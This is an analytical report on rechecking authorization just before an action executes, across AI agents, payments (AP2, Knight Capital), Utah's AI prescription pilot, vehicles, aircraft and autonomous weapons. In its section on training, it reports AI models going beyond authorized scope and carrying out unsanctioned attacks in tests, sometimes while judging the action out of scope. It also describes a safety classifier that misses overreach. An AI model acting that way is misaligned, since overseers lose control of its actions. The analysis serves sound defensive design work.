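Suppose one queued payment in a thousand has lapsed like Muro's, and the company loses the full $42,000 each time. The expected loss is then $42 per payment. If finance staff caught lapsed payments at the 13.6% rate of Anthropic's testers, asking them before every payment would save about $5.70 per payment, which may be less than the cost of their time. The saving would probably be smaller in practice, because d falls as staff are asked more questions. Software that rereads the fraud status would avoid most of the $42 loss without interrupting anyone.

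The software should recheck permissions often and ask people only when it can't settle the matter itself. Pochampally's scenarios vary four features that help identify those cases: whether the user asked for this particular action, how much is at stake, whether anyone can undo the action, and who will see the result. Models responded strongly to whether the user had asked for the action. Making an action irreversible reduced how often they acted by 16.7 to 63.3 percentage points, and raising the stakes reduced it by 0 to 65 points. They barely reacted to whether other people would see the result, which matters a good deal for an email to customers. Many of the scenario pairs on stakes and reversibility also changed something else, so these figures are rough.

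Anthropic's original design for auto mode divides actions in a similar way. File searches and other steps that change nothing skip review, as do edits inside the project folder, since the developer can inspect and reverse them. Shell commands, web requests and changes elsewhere go to the classifier unless a narrow rule already allows them. If the classifier refuses three actions in a row or twenty in a session, the software prompts the user. This seems sensible for coding, but a payment agent would need a much shorter list of actions that skip review.

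The wording of the question matters too. Pochampally replied to agents' questions with a plain "yes" and let them continue. After a simple request for permission, the agent went ahead in 117 of 120 cases. After a question about timing, it did so only a third of the time, because "yes" doesn't answer "now or later?". For a lapsed permission, a good question would include what had changed, for example: "The fraud team opened a review of this supplier after you approved the payment. Should I cancel it?" Repeating the original prompt wouldn't show the manager that anything had changed.

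Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of its permission prompts. Some of the plan rejections are surely about taste rather than safety, but they suggest that people read questions that are rare and about something they care about.

### How far training could replace an outside check

Training could plausibly remove many of the failures in these experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the status tool in 34 of 36 runs and Sonnet in 12, and the task doesn't explain the difference. A developer could train agents to check before every lasting change and to keep better records of who granted which permissions.

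The evidence on how well such training works is mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorized target in 48% of cases in a company test, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. But Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* describes simulations in which the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and went ahead anyway. Those tests also ran without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and Astra may have recognised that they were simulations. Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026 after tests found problems with staying in scope. GPT-6.2 Astra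 became available on 17 November, according to The Geek's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026).

Developers also train agents to persist, and an agent that treats obstacles as problems to solve may treat a lapsed permission the same way. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had become less likely to stop before finishing a task, and that OpenAI finds it hard to balance this persistence against staying within permitted limits.

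Using a second model as the checker helps, but it can make the same kind of mistake. Anthropic tested a classifier on 52 real cases where its coding agent had overreached, and the classifier missed 17%. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as authorizing the action. For instance, a request to tidy up a set of code changes doesn't authorize overwriting the project's history. The original classifier also received only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so its input would not have included a tool's reply that a supplier was under review.

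Better training also can't help an agent act on information it hasn't received. In the τ-bench runs, the revocation came after the agent last checked. In LangChain, the model had no turn between the change and the execution of the approved call, so it couldn't have stopped the call. In both cases, software at the execution boundary can still refuse the call.

For reversible office work, an agent that reliably rechecks a few seconds before acting may be good enough, and the company could skip the more elaborate controls. For payments and production releases, the outside check costs little compared with the possible loss, and it still works when an attacker has influenced the agent. Training still helps there with facts that no policy lists. If a supplier mentions in an email that it has gone into liquidation, a well-trained agent might stop and ask, while software that checks only the fraud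 status would let the payment through.

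## Payments and medical care

Payment companies and regulators have published detailed rules for software that acts on someone's behalf. The rules show which facts each scheme checks and how late it checks them.

### Signed mandates for agent purchases

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025, is a set of rules for purchases made by agents. According to AP2's documentation, today's payment systems assume that a person clicks "buy" on a trusted website. A merchant that receives an order from an agent can't tell whether the user authorized it. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, addresses this with mandates, which are signed digital records of what the user has permitted.

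Each purchase needs two mandates. The checkout mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy a particular basket of goods. The payment mandate shows the credential provider (the company that supplies the means of payment) that the agent may pay for that basket.

The merchant signs a record of the checkout, and both mandates contain a fingerprint of that record, which links them. If the merchant changes a price or the agent goes to another shop, the mandates no longer match the checkout. An expiry time limits how long the agent can use a mandate. AP2 doesn't specify what the checkout record must contain, so a mandate fixes the amount or the delivery address only if the merchant's record includes it.

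If the user is present for a purchase, they see the finished checkout and approve it. Otherwise they sign an "open" mandate that states limits, and the agent later signs a "closed" mandate for one specific checkout. The open mandate contains the agent's cryptographic key, so another agent can't use it, and AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish. In both cases the user approves on a screen that no language model controls, which makes it harder for a manipulated agent to misdescribe the terms.

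*Agents of Commerce*, an article that uses AP2's earlier terms, gives the example of a buyer who wants a certain model of running shoe as soon as it goes on sale. Suppose the buyer sets a top price of $120 and the agent finds the shoes at $95. Several things could change before it pays:

| Change | Buyer approved the exact checkout | Buyer approved limits in advance |
|---|---|---|
| The price rises to $110 | The buyer has to approve again | The agent can sign the new checkout itself |
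| The price rises to $130 | The buyer has to approve again | The merchant and the credential provider refuse |
| The agent switches to another shop | The buyer has to approve again | The purchase goes ahead if the limits allow that shop |
| The shop comes under investigation for fraud | The mandates still match | The mandates still match |
| The shop starts using a different bank account | The mandates still match, unless the checkout record names the account | The same |

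The last two rows resemble the supplier payment, where the instruction stayed the same but a fact about the payee changed. A bank or card network may catch such a change with its own fraud checks, but the mandates don't require these checks. The payment specification also has no step for cancelling a mandate early, so a buyer who changes their mind depends mainly on the expiry time.

For a card payment, three companies check the purchase in turn. The credential provider verifies the payment mandate before it releases a payment credential. The merchant then verifies the checkout mandate, and the merchant's payment processor confirms that the credential belongs to this checkout before it processes the charge. All of these checks must run as deterministic code, even at a company that uses a language model to handle its messages. If a mandate fails verification, the agent receives a signed receipt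 with an error and the purchase stops. For payment methods that push money to the merchant instead of letting the merchant collect it, the credential provider's check seems to be the last one before the money moves.

AP2 also has a rule meant to stop an agent from using one open mandate for several purchases. After presenting an open mandate, the agent must not present another until it has received a rejection of the first. But it is the shopping agent that must follow this rule, and the same specification treats that agent as a potential attacker. A shop that sees only its own checkout can't tell whether the agent has already made the purchase elsewhere. A credential provider that handles both payments could tell, if it keeps a record of each mandate. The rule also means that if the first shop's reply gets lost, an agent that follows the rule cannot try again.

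In a dispute, the mandates and receipts show what the user approved and what each company accepted. This record may prove to be AP2's main practical benefit, although the specification leaves the process for resolving disputes to others. The specification gives worked examples but no figures on fraud, disputes or wrongly refused purchases.

### The market-access rule and Knight Capital

Since 2011, the market-access rule (Rule 15c3-5) of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required stockbrokers to check orders automatically before they reach the market. It applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange, including those that give customers this access. Their systems must reject any order that would take the customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit, has a price or size outside set limits, appears to be a duplicate, or is for a trade the customer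 is not allowed to make. With narrow exceptions, the broker itself must control these checks, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

Total exposure is the fact that most needs to be current. When the SEC adopted the market-access rule in 2010, it explained that brokers should count orders when they enter them, rather than when the trades happen, because a fast system can send thousands of orders before the first results come back. This is the same idea as reserving part of a budget before acting. AP2's mandates establish that a user permitted one purchase, while the market-access rule limits the total damage a broker's orders can do, whether or not anyone wanted them.

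The Knight Capital case shows what can happen when the check is in the wrong place. Knight's trading system was conventional software with no AI model. According to the SEC's order of October 2013, Knight was preparing its order router for a new trading programme in the summer of 2012. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on this old function.

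On the morning of 1 August, customers' orders with that setting on reached the eighth server. The old function split each order into smaller ones and kept sending them, because years earlier Knight had moved the code that signalled when an order was complete. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million. The SEC later fined it $12 million in the first case brought under the market-access rule.

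Knight's controls checked customers' orders before they reached the router. Those orders were legitimate, and the fault occurred afterwards. The SEC found that Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. The unwanted positions accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but no automatic block enforced that limit.

Knight's staff also failed to stop the error. Its systems sent them 97 emails about it before the market opened, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function there too.

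An agent's payment tool could fail in the same way. The agent might submit exactly the payment a manager approved, but a faulty program behind the tool might send it fifty times. The final check therefore has to come after every component that can copy or alter the action. The market-access rule had applied to Knight for a year by then, so a legal duty to check orders did not guarantee a check at the right point. It is impossible to tell from one failure how many errors the rule has prevented at other brokers.

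### Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals

In medicine, Utah has let a company called Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions since around the start of 2026. The terms are in Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft". Its limits read much like a capability envelope:

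| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| Permitted action | Renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days and send it to a pharmacy |
| Drugs | A fixed list of 192 entries, with no controlled substances |
| Prohibited | Starting a new prescription or changing a treatment |
| Facts to confirm | The patient's identity, the label or bottle, the latest prescription on record, symptoms, side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent tests |
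| Physician review | Before dispatch for the first 250 patients; afterwards for the next 1,000; then 5–10% of renewals each month |
| Referral to a physician | A newer prescription with a different dose, conflicting information, a complex case or a safety concern; also whenever the patient or pharmacist asks |

If the software can't identify the patient or read the prescription, it declines the request and gives an email address for technical help. If its check of the patient's condition raises a medical concern, it passes the case to a physician, who decides what to do.

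Press accounts of the review phases differ from the agreement. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reported that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, which would be many more than the first 250 patients.

The state's permission is itself conditional. Utah agrees not to enforce certain licensing laws as long as Doctronic keeps to the terms. The permission lasts 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more. Either the Office or Doctronic can end it at any time for any reason.

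The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected in an April letter that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). The board wanted the pilot suspended because renewing a prescription can require a doctor to reassess the patient. The state kept the pilot running, although HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that two drugs were later removed from the list.

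### What the prescription record leaves out

Doctronic checks a patient's latest prescription through Surescripts, a national network that pharmacies and clinics use to exchange prescription data. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that this record shows which drugs a patient has received but does not reliably include laboratory results, blood pressure, new diagnoses or hospital notes. A prescription may therefore still look active after a hospital has stopped the drug.

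The Office considered requiring Doctronic to either obtain each patient's full health record or arrange a free video appointment. It recommended requiring Doctronic only to encourage one or the other and record why a patient declines. Its main argument was that ordinary care often works no better, because covering doctors approve renewals with little review and pharmacists in most states can supply some refills from dispensing history alone. A strict rule would also exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help, since by one estimate 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider.

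The memo concedes a weakness in the comparison with ordinary care. An emergency doctor who lacks the record can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know them. Old and new test results also matter most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic's renewals treat.

The Office relies on the drug list to reduce this risk and says the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The exclusion is evidently not strict, because the list includes metformin, for which the same memo says kidney function is relevant, and the diuretic chlorthalidone, for which the memo proposes a new blood-test requirement.

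The memo also proposes stricter rules for particular drugs. For the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, for example, Doctronic would ask about bleeding before every refill and send any positive answer to a physician. Current laboratory values would also have to be on file before a refill was released. These were proposals in May 2026, separate from the terms the parties had signed.

### A blood test that arrives after the decision

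An invented case shows why a test result on file may not be enough. A patient takes chlorthalidone for high blood pressure. The drug can lower potassium in the blood, and a severe fall can disturb the heart's rhythm. She requests a renewal at 9 a.m. Her file has a three-week-old blood test with a normal potassium level of 4.1 millimoles per litre, and the AI recommends another 90 days of the drug. The request then waits for a Doctronic physician.

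At 11.30, a laboratory sends her own clinic a new result of 2.9, which is well below normal. The Doctronic physician approves the renewal at 2 p.m. from the information the AI gathered that morning. What happens next depends on the check before dispatch:

| Check just before dispatch | Result |
|---|---|
| Query Surescripts again | The prescription history hasn't changed, so the renewal goes out |
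| Confirm that a recent blood test is on file | The three-week-old test passes, so the renewal goes out |
| Fetch the health record again and compare its latest test with the one used | The new result sends the case back to a physician |
| Fetch the health record, but the service doesn't answer | The renewal waits for a person to decide |

The agreement places the Surescripts query before the medical assessment and lists no second query before dispatch. The memo's proposed rule for chlorthalidone requires a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill, which the old test could satisfy. Only the third check requires the potassium level to be current at release.

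The physician's review allows more time for a result to arrive after the software has decided on the renewal. Without the review, the software could send the renewal within seconds of deciding, which would almost eliminate this gap. The solution is to reread the record after the review, because dropping the review would remove a check on the AI's judgement.

The patient's own doctor may not be able to help either, because Doctronic does not alert the original prescriber to a renewal, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), though it does send the data to Surescripts. If the new result arrives after dispatch, the pharmacy can still withhold the drug if the patient has not collected it, but somebody has to tell the pharmacy about the result.

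Refusing to renew a prescription can also do harm, unlike holding an invoice for an afternoon. The memo cites an estimate that not taking medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. When a record service is down, a short supply may be safer than none. Utah already lets pharmacists supply an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. When the new result is known and bad, a physician needs to see it before the prescription is renewed.

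In *Intent-Governed Loops for Accountable Agentic AI*, Haryanto proposes a general version of this recheck for medicine and finance. As in Shajari's system, the software would track which evidence each recommendation depends on. It would refresh that evidence, apply fixed rules, and then ask a second language model to judge the action. The algorithm does not refresh the evidence again before the action goes out, so it could miss a laboratory result that arrives while the second model is working. Haryanto lists such timing problems as unsolved and has not built or tested the system.

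### Results from the pilot

After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit. The Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

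Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the pilot's first five months of data. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. When that physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case, and at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time. The AI referred the other 28% of cases to a physician, who considered 31% of those referrals overcautious.

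At these rates, 1,000 requests would produce 720 recommended renewals, about 22 of which would satisfy neither physician. Those 22 renewals would not necessarily harm patients. But if Doctronic reached the phase where physicians review 5–10% of renewals, they would see only one or two of the 22, and only after dispatch.

The agreement rates also can't show whether the AI missed an important fact, because physicians judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. In the chlorthalidone case, the AI and the physician would have agreed, and both would have been wrong. Some physicians asked for confirmatory laboratory results, which suggests they noticed the gap in at least a few cases.

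The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians and the sample was small. The state has started an independent review. Seven months into the partnership, a physician still had to approve every renewal, so these results don't measure how patients fare when the AI sends renewals by itself.

Utah has since set clearer tests for reducing human review. Doctronic's agreement lists measures, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no thresholds for them. Nolla Health, which began offering AI prescriptions for acne creams and gels in October 2026, must reach 95% agreement with physicians and miss no cases that required an immediate stop, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). The state must also approve each reduction in review.

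Nolla's first phase covers only 100 patients, as HealthDay reports. Even if all 100 had a reason to stop and the software caught every one, the true miss rate could still be about 3%:

(1 − 0.03)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Software that missed 3% of such cases would have about a 5% chance of getting through 100 without a miss. Most patients will have no reason to stop, so the real test will be weaker. That may be acceptable for acne creams, but not for blood thinners.

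### Approving model changes in advance

The results also describe the software as it was during those months. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after physicians judged some referrals overcautious. The agreement allows regular updates and training on clinical outcomes, but does not state that an update restarts the physician review. A changed model could therefore operate under the lighter review that an earlier version qualified for. TechTarget quotes Michelle Mello of Stanford, who warns more generally that companies may make significant changes to an AI tool without the scrutiny it received at first.

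The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a procedure, called a predetermined change control plan, for such changes to medical devices. Congress wrote it into law in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for devices that use AI in December 2024. Normally, a manufacturer needs a new authorization before significantly changing a device. With a plan, the manufacturer describes certain future changes in its original application, and the FDA reviews them along with the device.

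The guidance recommends three parts:

1. A description of each planned change.
2. A protocol for making it, including the data, the retraining method, the tests with their pass marks, and how users will receive the update.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the changes might affect one another.

For example, a company that sells software for reading heart scans might plan to retrain it on images from a new scanner. The plan could require the new version to find at least 90% of diseased hearts in a fixed test set, with no loss of accuracy on the old scanner. The company can release the new version without another application if it passes, and keeps the old version in use otherwise. Teaching the software to detect a different disease would fall outside this plan and generally need a new application.

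A change control plan resembles a transition envelope because both list in advance the changes that can be made without ending a permission. This comparison is an interpretation that the FDA does not make. Unlike an envelope, a plan also requires each new version to pass specified tests. An unlisted change suspends an agent's grant, but a device manufacturer can keep selling the version the FDA authorized while it applies for authorization of the new one.

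They also differ in who observes the change. Zhang and Zhang's monitor runs outside the agent. Under a change control plan, the manufacturer does the testing and keeps the records. The FDA can inspect those records but doesn't approve each update before release, so the plan depends on the manufacturer following its own protocol. The FDA's approval of a plan is a judgement about the method and gives no direct evidence that patients do better after the updates.

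No such plan is likely to govern Doctronic soon, because the FDA has signalled that it does not intend to intervene in Utah's pilot, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah could write something similar into its own agreements. For instance, it might let Doctronic freely correct the wording of a question, but require physicians to review the next 250 patients' prescriptions before they are sent whenever the company changes the model or loosens its referral rules.

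## Vehicles, aircraft and weapons

A moving car can't safely suspend action during a check the way a company can hold a payment while it checks the supplier. If the car's software refuses every further action, the car keeps rolling, and if it brakes hard, the driver behind may hit it. The limits also depend on road conditions, since a safe speed on a dry road can be too fast after rain.

### Operational design domains

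Standard J3016, from the engineering association SAE International, defines the levels of driving automation. It uses "operational design domain" for the conditions in which a driving system's developers designed it to work, such as certain roads, weather, areas and times of day. An envelope describes the system's authority rather than its ability, so it matches the domain only if a regulator or operator permits driving inside the domain and nowhere else.

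When a trip can't or shouldn't continue, J3016 calls for a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. At Level 3, a person in the car must be ready to take over when asked, while a Level 4 system has to reach the minimal risk condition itself. Stopping in the lane can qualify, although the hard shoulder is usually better.

UN Regulation 157 sets rules for Level 3 systems that drive on motorways. If the end of the system's operating domain is known in advance, for example at an exit, the system must alert the driver to take over early enough that the car could still stop before that point if the driver didn't respond. If the problem is unexpected, the system must alert the driver as soon as it detects the problem. If the driver doesn't respond, the car normally waits at least 10 seconds, then switches on its hazard lights and slows down in its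 lane, aiming to brake no harder than 4 m/s².

At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, a car covers about 361 metres in those 10 seconds and another 163 metres while braking. It must therefore issue its request at least 524 metres before its domain ends. A check at the boundary itself, where EBL-Core would put it for a payment, would be about half a kilometre too late.

### How a wet road lowers the limit

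Ignoring reaction time, a car travelling at speed v needs a distance

d = v² / (2μg)

to stop, where μ is the friction between tyres and road and g is 9.81 m/s². Suppose a car is doing 25 m/s (90 km/h) and its sensors show 60 metres of clear road:

| Road | Friction | Distance to stop from 25 m/s | Highest speed that allows a stop within 60 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.7 | 46 m | 28.7 m/s |
| Wet | 0.4 | 80 m | 21.7 m/s |

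The car is allowed to drive at 25 m/s on the dry road but not on the wet one, although its software, sensors and route are the same. If it entered the wet stretch at 25 m/s and a stationary object came into view 60 metres ahead, it would brake fully and still hit the object at about 12 m/s. The highest speed from which it could stop in that distance is 21.7 m/s. To slow to that speed with gentle braking of 2 m/s², it has to start braking about 39 metres before the wet stretch.

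A reaction time of half a second adds 12.5 metres to the stopping distance at this speed, which leaves only 2 metres to spare on the dry road.

Friction is a premise the car can't look up in a database, so it has to estimate friction from things like rain, temperature and wheel slip. When the estimate is uncertain, the car can assume the lower figure and slow down, so missing information makes the trip slower instead of ending it. Payments have no equivalent to slowing down, because sending half the money to a supplier under fraud review does not halve the harm in any useful sense.

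### When the fallback does harm

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm. According to Waymo, its cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the surge in requests delayed the replies, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. A request from one car causes little delay, but a single event can prompt requests from a whole fleet at once, when the staff and the streets are least able to handle them.

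A worse case happened in the same city in October 2023. A driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her and stopped. The robotaxi's software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and then pulled over to reach a minimal risk condition, dragging her about 20 feet. This fallback was itself an action, and it relied on the false premise that nobody was under the car. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month.

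People can also trigger a fallback on purpose. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco found that they could immobilise a robotaxi by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet.

### Runtime assurance in aircraft

Flight software that uses machine learning can be too complex for engineers to verify in full. Runtime assurance lets an aircraft use it under the supervision of simpler software that engineers can verify. ASTM F3269, a standard practice first published in 2017, describes the arrangement. A safety monitor tracks the aircraft while the complex function flies it. If the aircraft comes close to a limit, a switch hands control to a recovery function, which might level the wings, climb or turn back. Of these components, only the monitor, switch and recovery function need thorough assurance.

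The handover has to come early enough for the recovery to work. Let S be the set of safe states, and let R be the smaller set of states from which the recovery function can keep the aircraft in S from then on. If the aircraft is in state x and the complex function issues command u, the monitor lets the command through only if the resulting state f(x, u) is still in R:

f(x, u) ∈ R ⊆ S

Suppose a drone flies at 30 m/s straight towards a boundary it must not cross, and its recovery function can turn it with a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s². The radius of the turn is v²/a, or 180 metres. If the handover to the recovery function takes half a second, the drone covers another 15 metres, so the handover must begin at least 195 metres from the boundary. With a tailwind of 10 m/s, the same turn and delay need about 304 metres, so a drone 250 metres from the boundary is already too close to avoid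 crossing it.

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, in service on the F-16 since 2014, follows the same pattern, with a human pilot in place of the complex function. It compares the jet's predicted recovery path with a terrain map. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up, and then returns control to the pilot. Its designers ranked doing no harm and not impeding the pilot above preventing collisions, so it acts at the last moment. By 2021, the Air Force credited it with saving at least ten pilots, some of whom had lost consciousness in a dive. This record is strong evidence that a late, simple handover can work, at least where the danger is as clearly defined as terrain.

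There is less evidence from aircraft flown by AI. Between December 2022 and September 2023, the Air Force and the research agency DARPA made 21 test flights with AI agents on the X-62A, a modified F-16, including dogfights against a crewed jet. Safety pilots on board could take over, and DARPA reported that they never had to during the dogfights. This is encouraging about the agents, but it is little evidence of how well a handover would work.

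### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator action. It also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected. Testing must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a timeframe and geographic area consistent with what the commander and operator intend. A weapon that can't do this must end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing.

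According to Scharre (2023) of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, the limit on area was new in 2023. The original directive limited only time. He also points out that testing previously had to "ensure" the required behaviour, so "sufficient confidence" is a softer requirement.

The 2023 directive may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September. On 16 September, Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still described the 2023 version as the department's requirement.

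A short time limit reduces how much an area can change between a commander's assessment and an attack, but neither it nor a limit on area detects the changes that still occur. Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target, to attack armoured vehicles within four square kilometres for 30 minutes. In the twelfth minute, a crew climbs out and surrenders. An attack on them would now be unlawful, but the munition is still within both limits. Banner and Backbone's *Banner Brief*, a newsletter, reports that the Red Cross worries autonomous weapons cannot tell surrendering soldiers from fighters. The directive requires compliance with the law of war and a design that accounts for risks to non-targets, but it doesn't specify how a weapon would recognise a surrender.

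Asking the operator requires a working radio link. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) says these weapons are expected to be useful because they could operate where communications have failed or an enemy is jamming them. If a weapon can neither reach its operator nor stay within its limits, the directive requires it to end the engagement. But if losing the link alone ended every engagement, an enemy could defeat the weapon with a jammer.

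Ending an engagement can also lead to deaths on the defending side. If a ship's defences stop firing because of uncertainty about a target, a missile may get through. The directive's glossary allows for this by defining minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while meeting the mission's objectives, not as "never engaging targets".

### New reviews after a change

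Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. The approval doesn't cover a modified version if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ too much from what the officials reviewed. The military must also have a way to monitor changes in environment, data inputs and use.

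This comes fairly close to a transition envelope for a type of weapon, since a change of environment can end an approval even if the weapon stays the same. It is looser because somebody has to judge whether a difference is substantial, and because the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for urgent military need. Some weapons don't need the review at all, including operator-supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks and target equipment, not people.

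It is unclear whether the monitoring happens. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Three of 10 officials working on military AI projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The survey concerned a separate memo on responsible AI, and some projects were at an early stage, so it does not show that anyone broke the directive.

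### Human judgment and the speed of war

The main dispute is over how much people have to decide. The directive says weapons must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" when force is used. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) notes that this phrase has never had a clear definition. The directive doesn't require manual control or a human in the loop, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains. A person must assess the environment and decide to deploy the weapon, but it can then operate by itself, so the human check may come well before the execution boundary.

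Critics doubt that approving each strike is enough to put a person in control. The governance researcher Anna Mysyshyn told a congressional hearing that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", according to Military Times. She questioned whether someone supervising several systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and step in before it did harm. By comparison, Regulation 157 gives drivers at least 10 seconds to take over one car, and they only have to judge the road ahead.

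Defenders reply that a slow decision can lose a battle. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revised targeting doctrine, according to which the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. These statements are compatible, since the doctrine is about future warfare and the Pentagon was describing current practice, but they suggest that current practice is a choice the Pentagon may revise. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive sets requirements and does not prohibit any particular weapon.

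The need for speed is a better argument for skipping a recheck when a ship is under missile attack than when a munition circles for half an hour, which leaves time to check with an operator if the communications link works. According to Liang, the Senate's draft of the 2027 defence bill would require ways for operators to intervene or terminate, and fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. Congressional leaders were still negotiating the final bill in late November 2026, Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reports. Gallego (2026), a US senator, had written to the defence secretary about the risks of rewriting the directive quickly, and asked how the Pentagon would limit them if a new version shortened testing or curtailed human judgment.

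### Agents that operate devices

Language-model agents can also control physical equipment, such as heaters and robot arms. *ADF-EA* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Huawei system that checks each command against the device's current state before sending it. Approving a plan doesn't authorise its later steps, because the device's state may change before they run.

In their example, a robot has to open a cabinet, put an object inside and close the door. The agent asks to open the cabinet again after it has already tried once. The right answer depends on what happened in between:

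| What the evidence shows | Response |
|---|---|
| The first attempt failed | Allow a retry, if the rules for this device permit one |
| The door opened but has since closed, and the robot still needs it open | Allow it as a repair |
| Nobody can tell whether the first attempt worked | Look again or stop |
| The door is still open | Refuse the request as redundant |

A repair doesn't count as a retry, because the first attempt succeeded, but it counts towards the limit on physical actions, which stops the agent from reopening a faulty door forever.

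The software does not accept a device's acknowledgement as proof that anything happened. For a heater that should reach 79–81°C, it requires three consecutive readings from a separate sensor, each no more than 20 seconds old. After a lost reply, a robot can often look at the door to see what happened, whereas a company making a payment has to rely on what the bank reports.

Checking the current state doesn't always show whether an earlier command was carried out. Suppose a laboratory robot receives a command to add acid to a flask, the connection drops, and no sensor can show whether the acid went in. Li and colleagues prove that no controller can then guarantee that it will finish the job and also never add the acid twice or report success falsely. To guarantee finishing, the controller must eventually try again in case the acid didn't go in, but this adds a second dose if it did. ADF-EA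 gives up the guarantee of finishing.

In simulated tests, the system completed all 14 tasks it was meant to finish, with no forbidden commands. In simulations across five agent frameworks, it also blocked all 50 calls to unavailable devices and preserved all 50 permitted completions. The proofs assume complete mediation and correct rules for each device. A wrong entry in those rules would lead both the agent and the check to the wrong result.

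Stopping is usually safe for a cabinet door. But a heater that is already on will keep heating if the software withholds the next command, so something else has to switch it off.

### Refusal and safe fallback

A fail-closed system refuses an action when it can't confirm that the action is permitted. This works when nothing much happens in the meantime. Where something is already under way, the system also needs a fallback:

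| Situation | Effect of refusing and doing nothing else | Possible fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier payment with unknown fraud status | The payment waits | Usually none needed |
| Car about to leave its domain | The car keeps moving | Slow down and stop away from traffic |
| Drone approaching a boundary | The drone flies on without new commands | Hand over to a simple controller that turns it back |
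| Loitering munition past its time limit | An armed drone stays in the air | Disarm and come down in a place chosen beforehand |
| Software update installed on half the servers | Old and new versions run side by side | Restore the old version everywhere |

The last row is about ordinary software, which needs a fallback just as physical machines do. Restoring the old version can be unsafe, as Knight Capital's staff found when they removed the new code.

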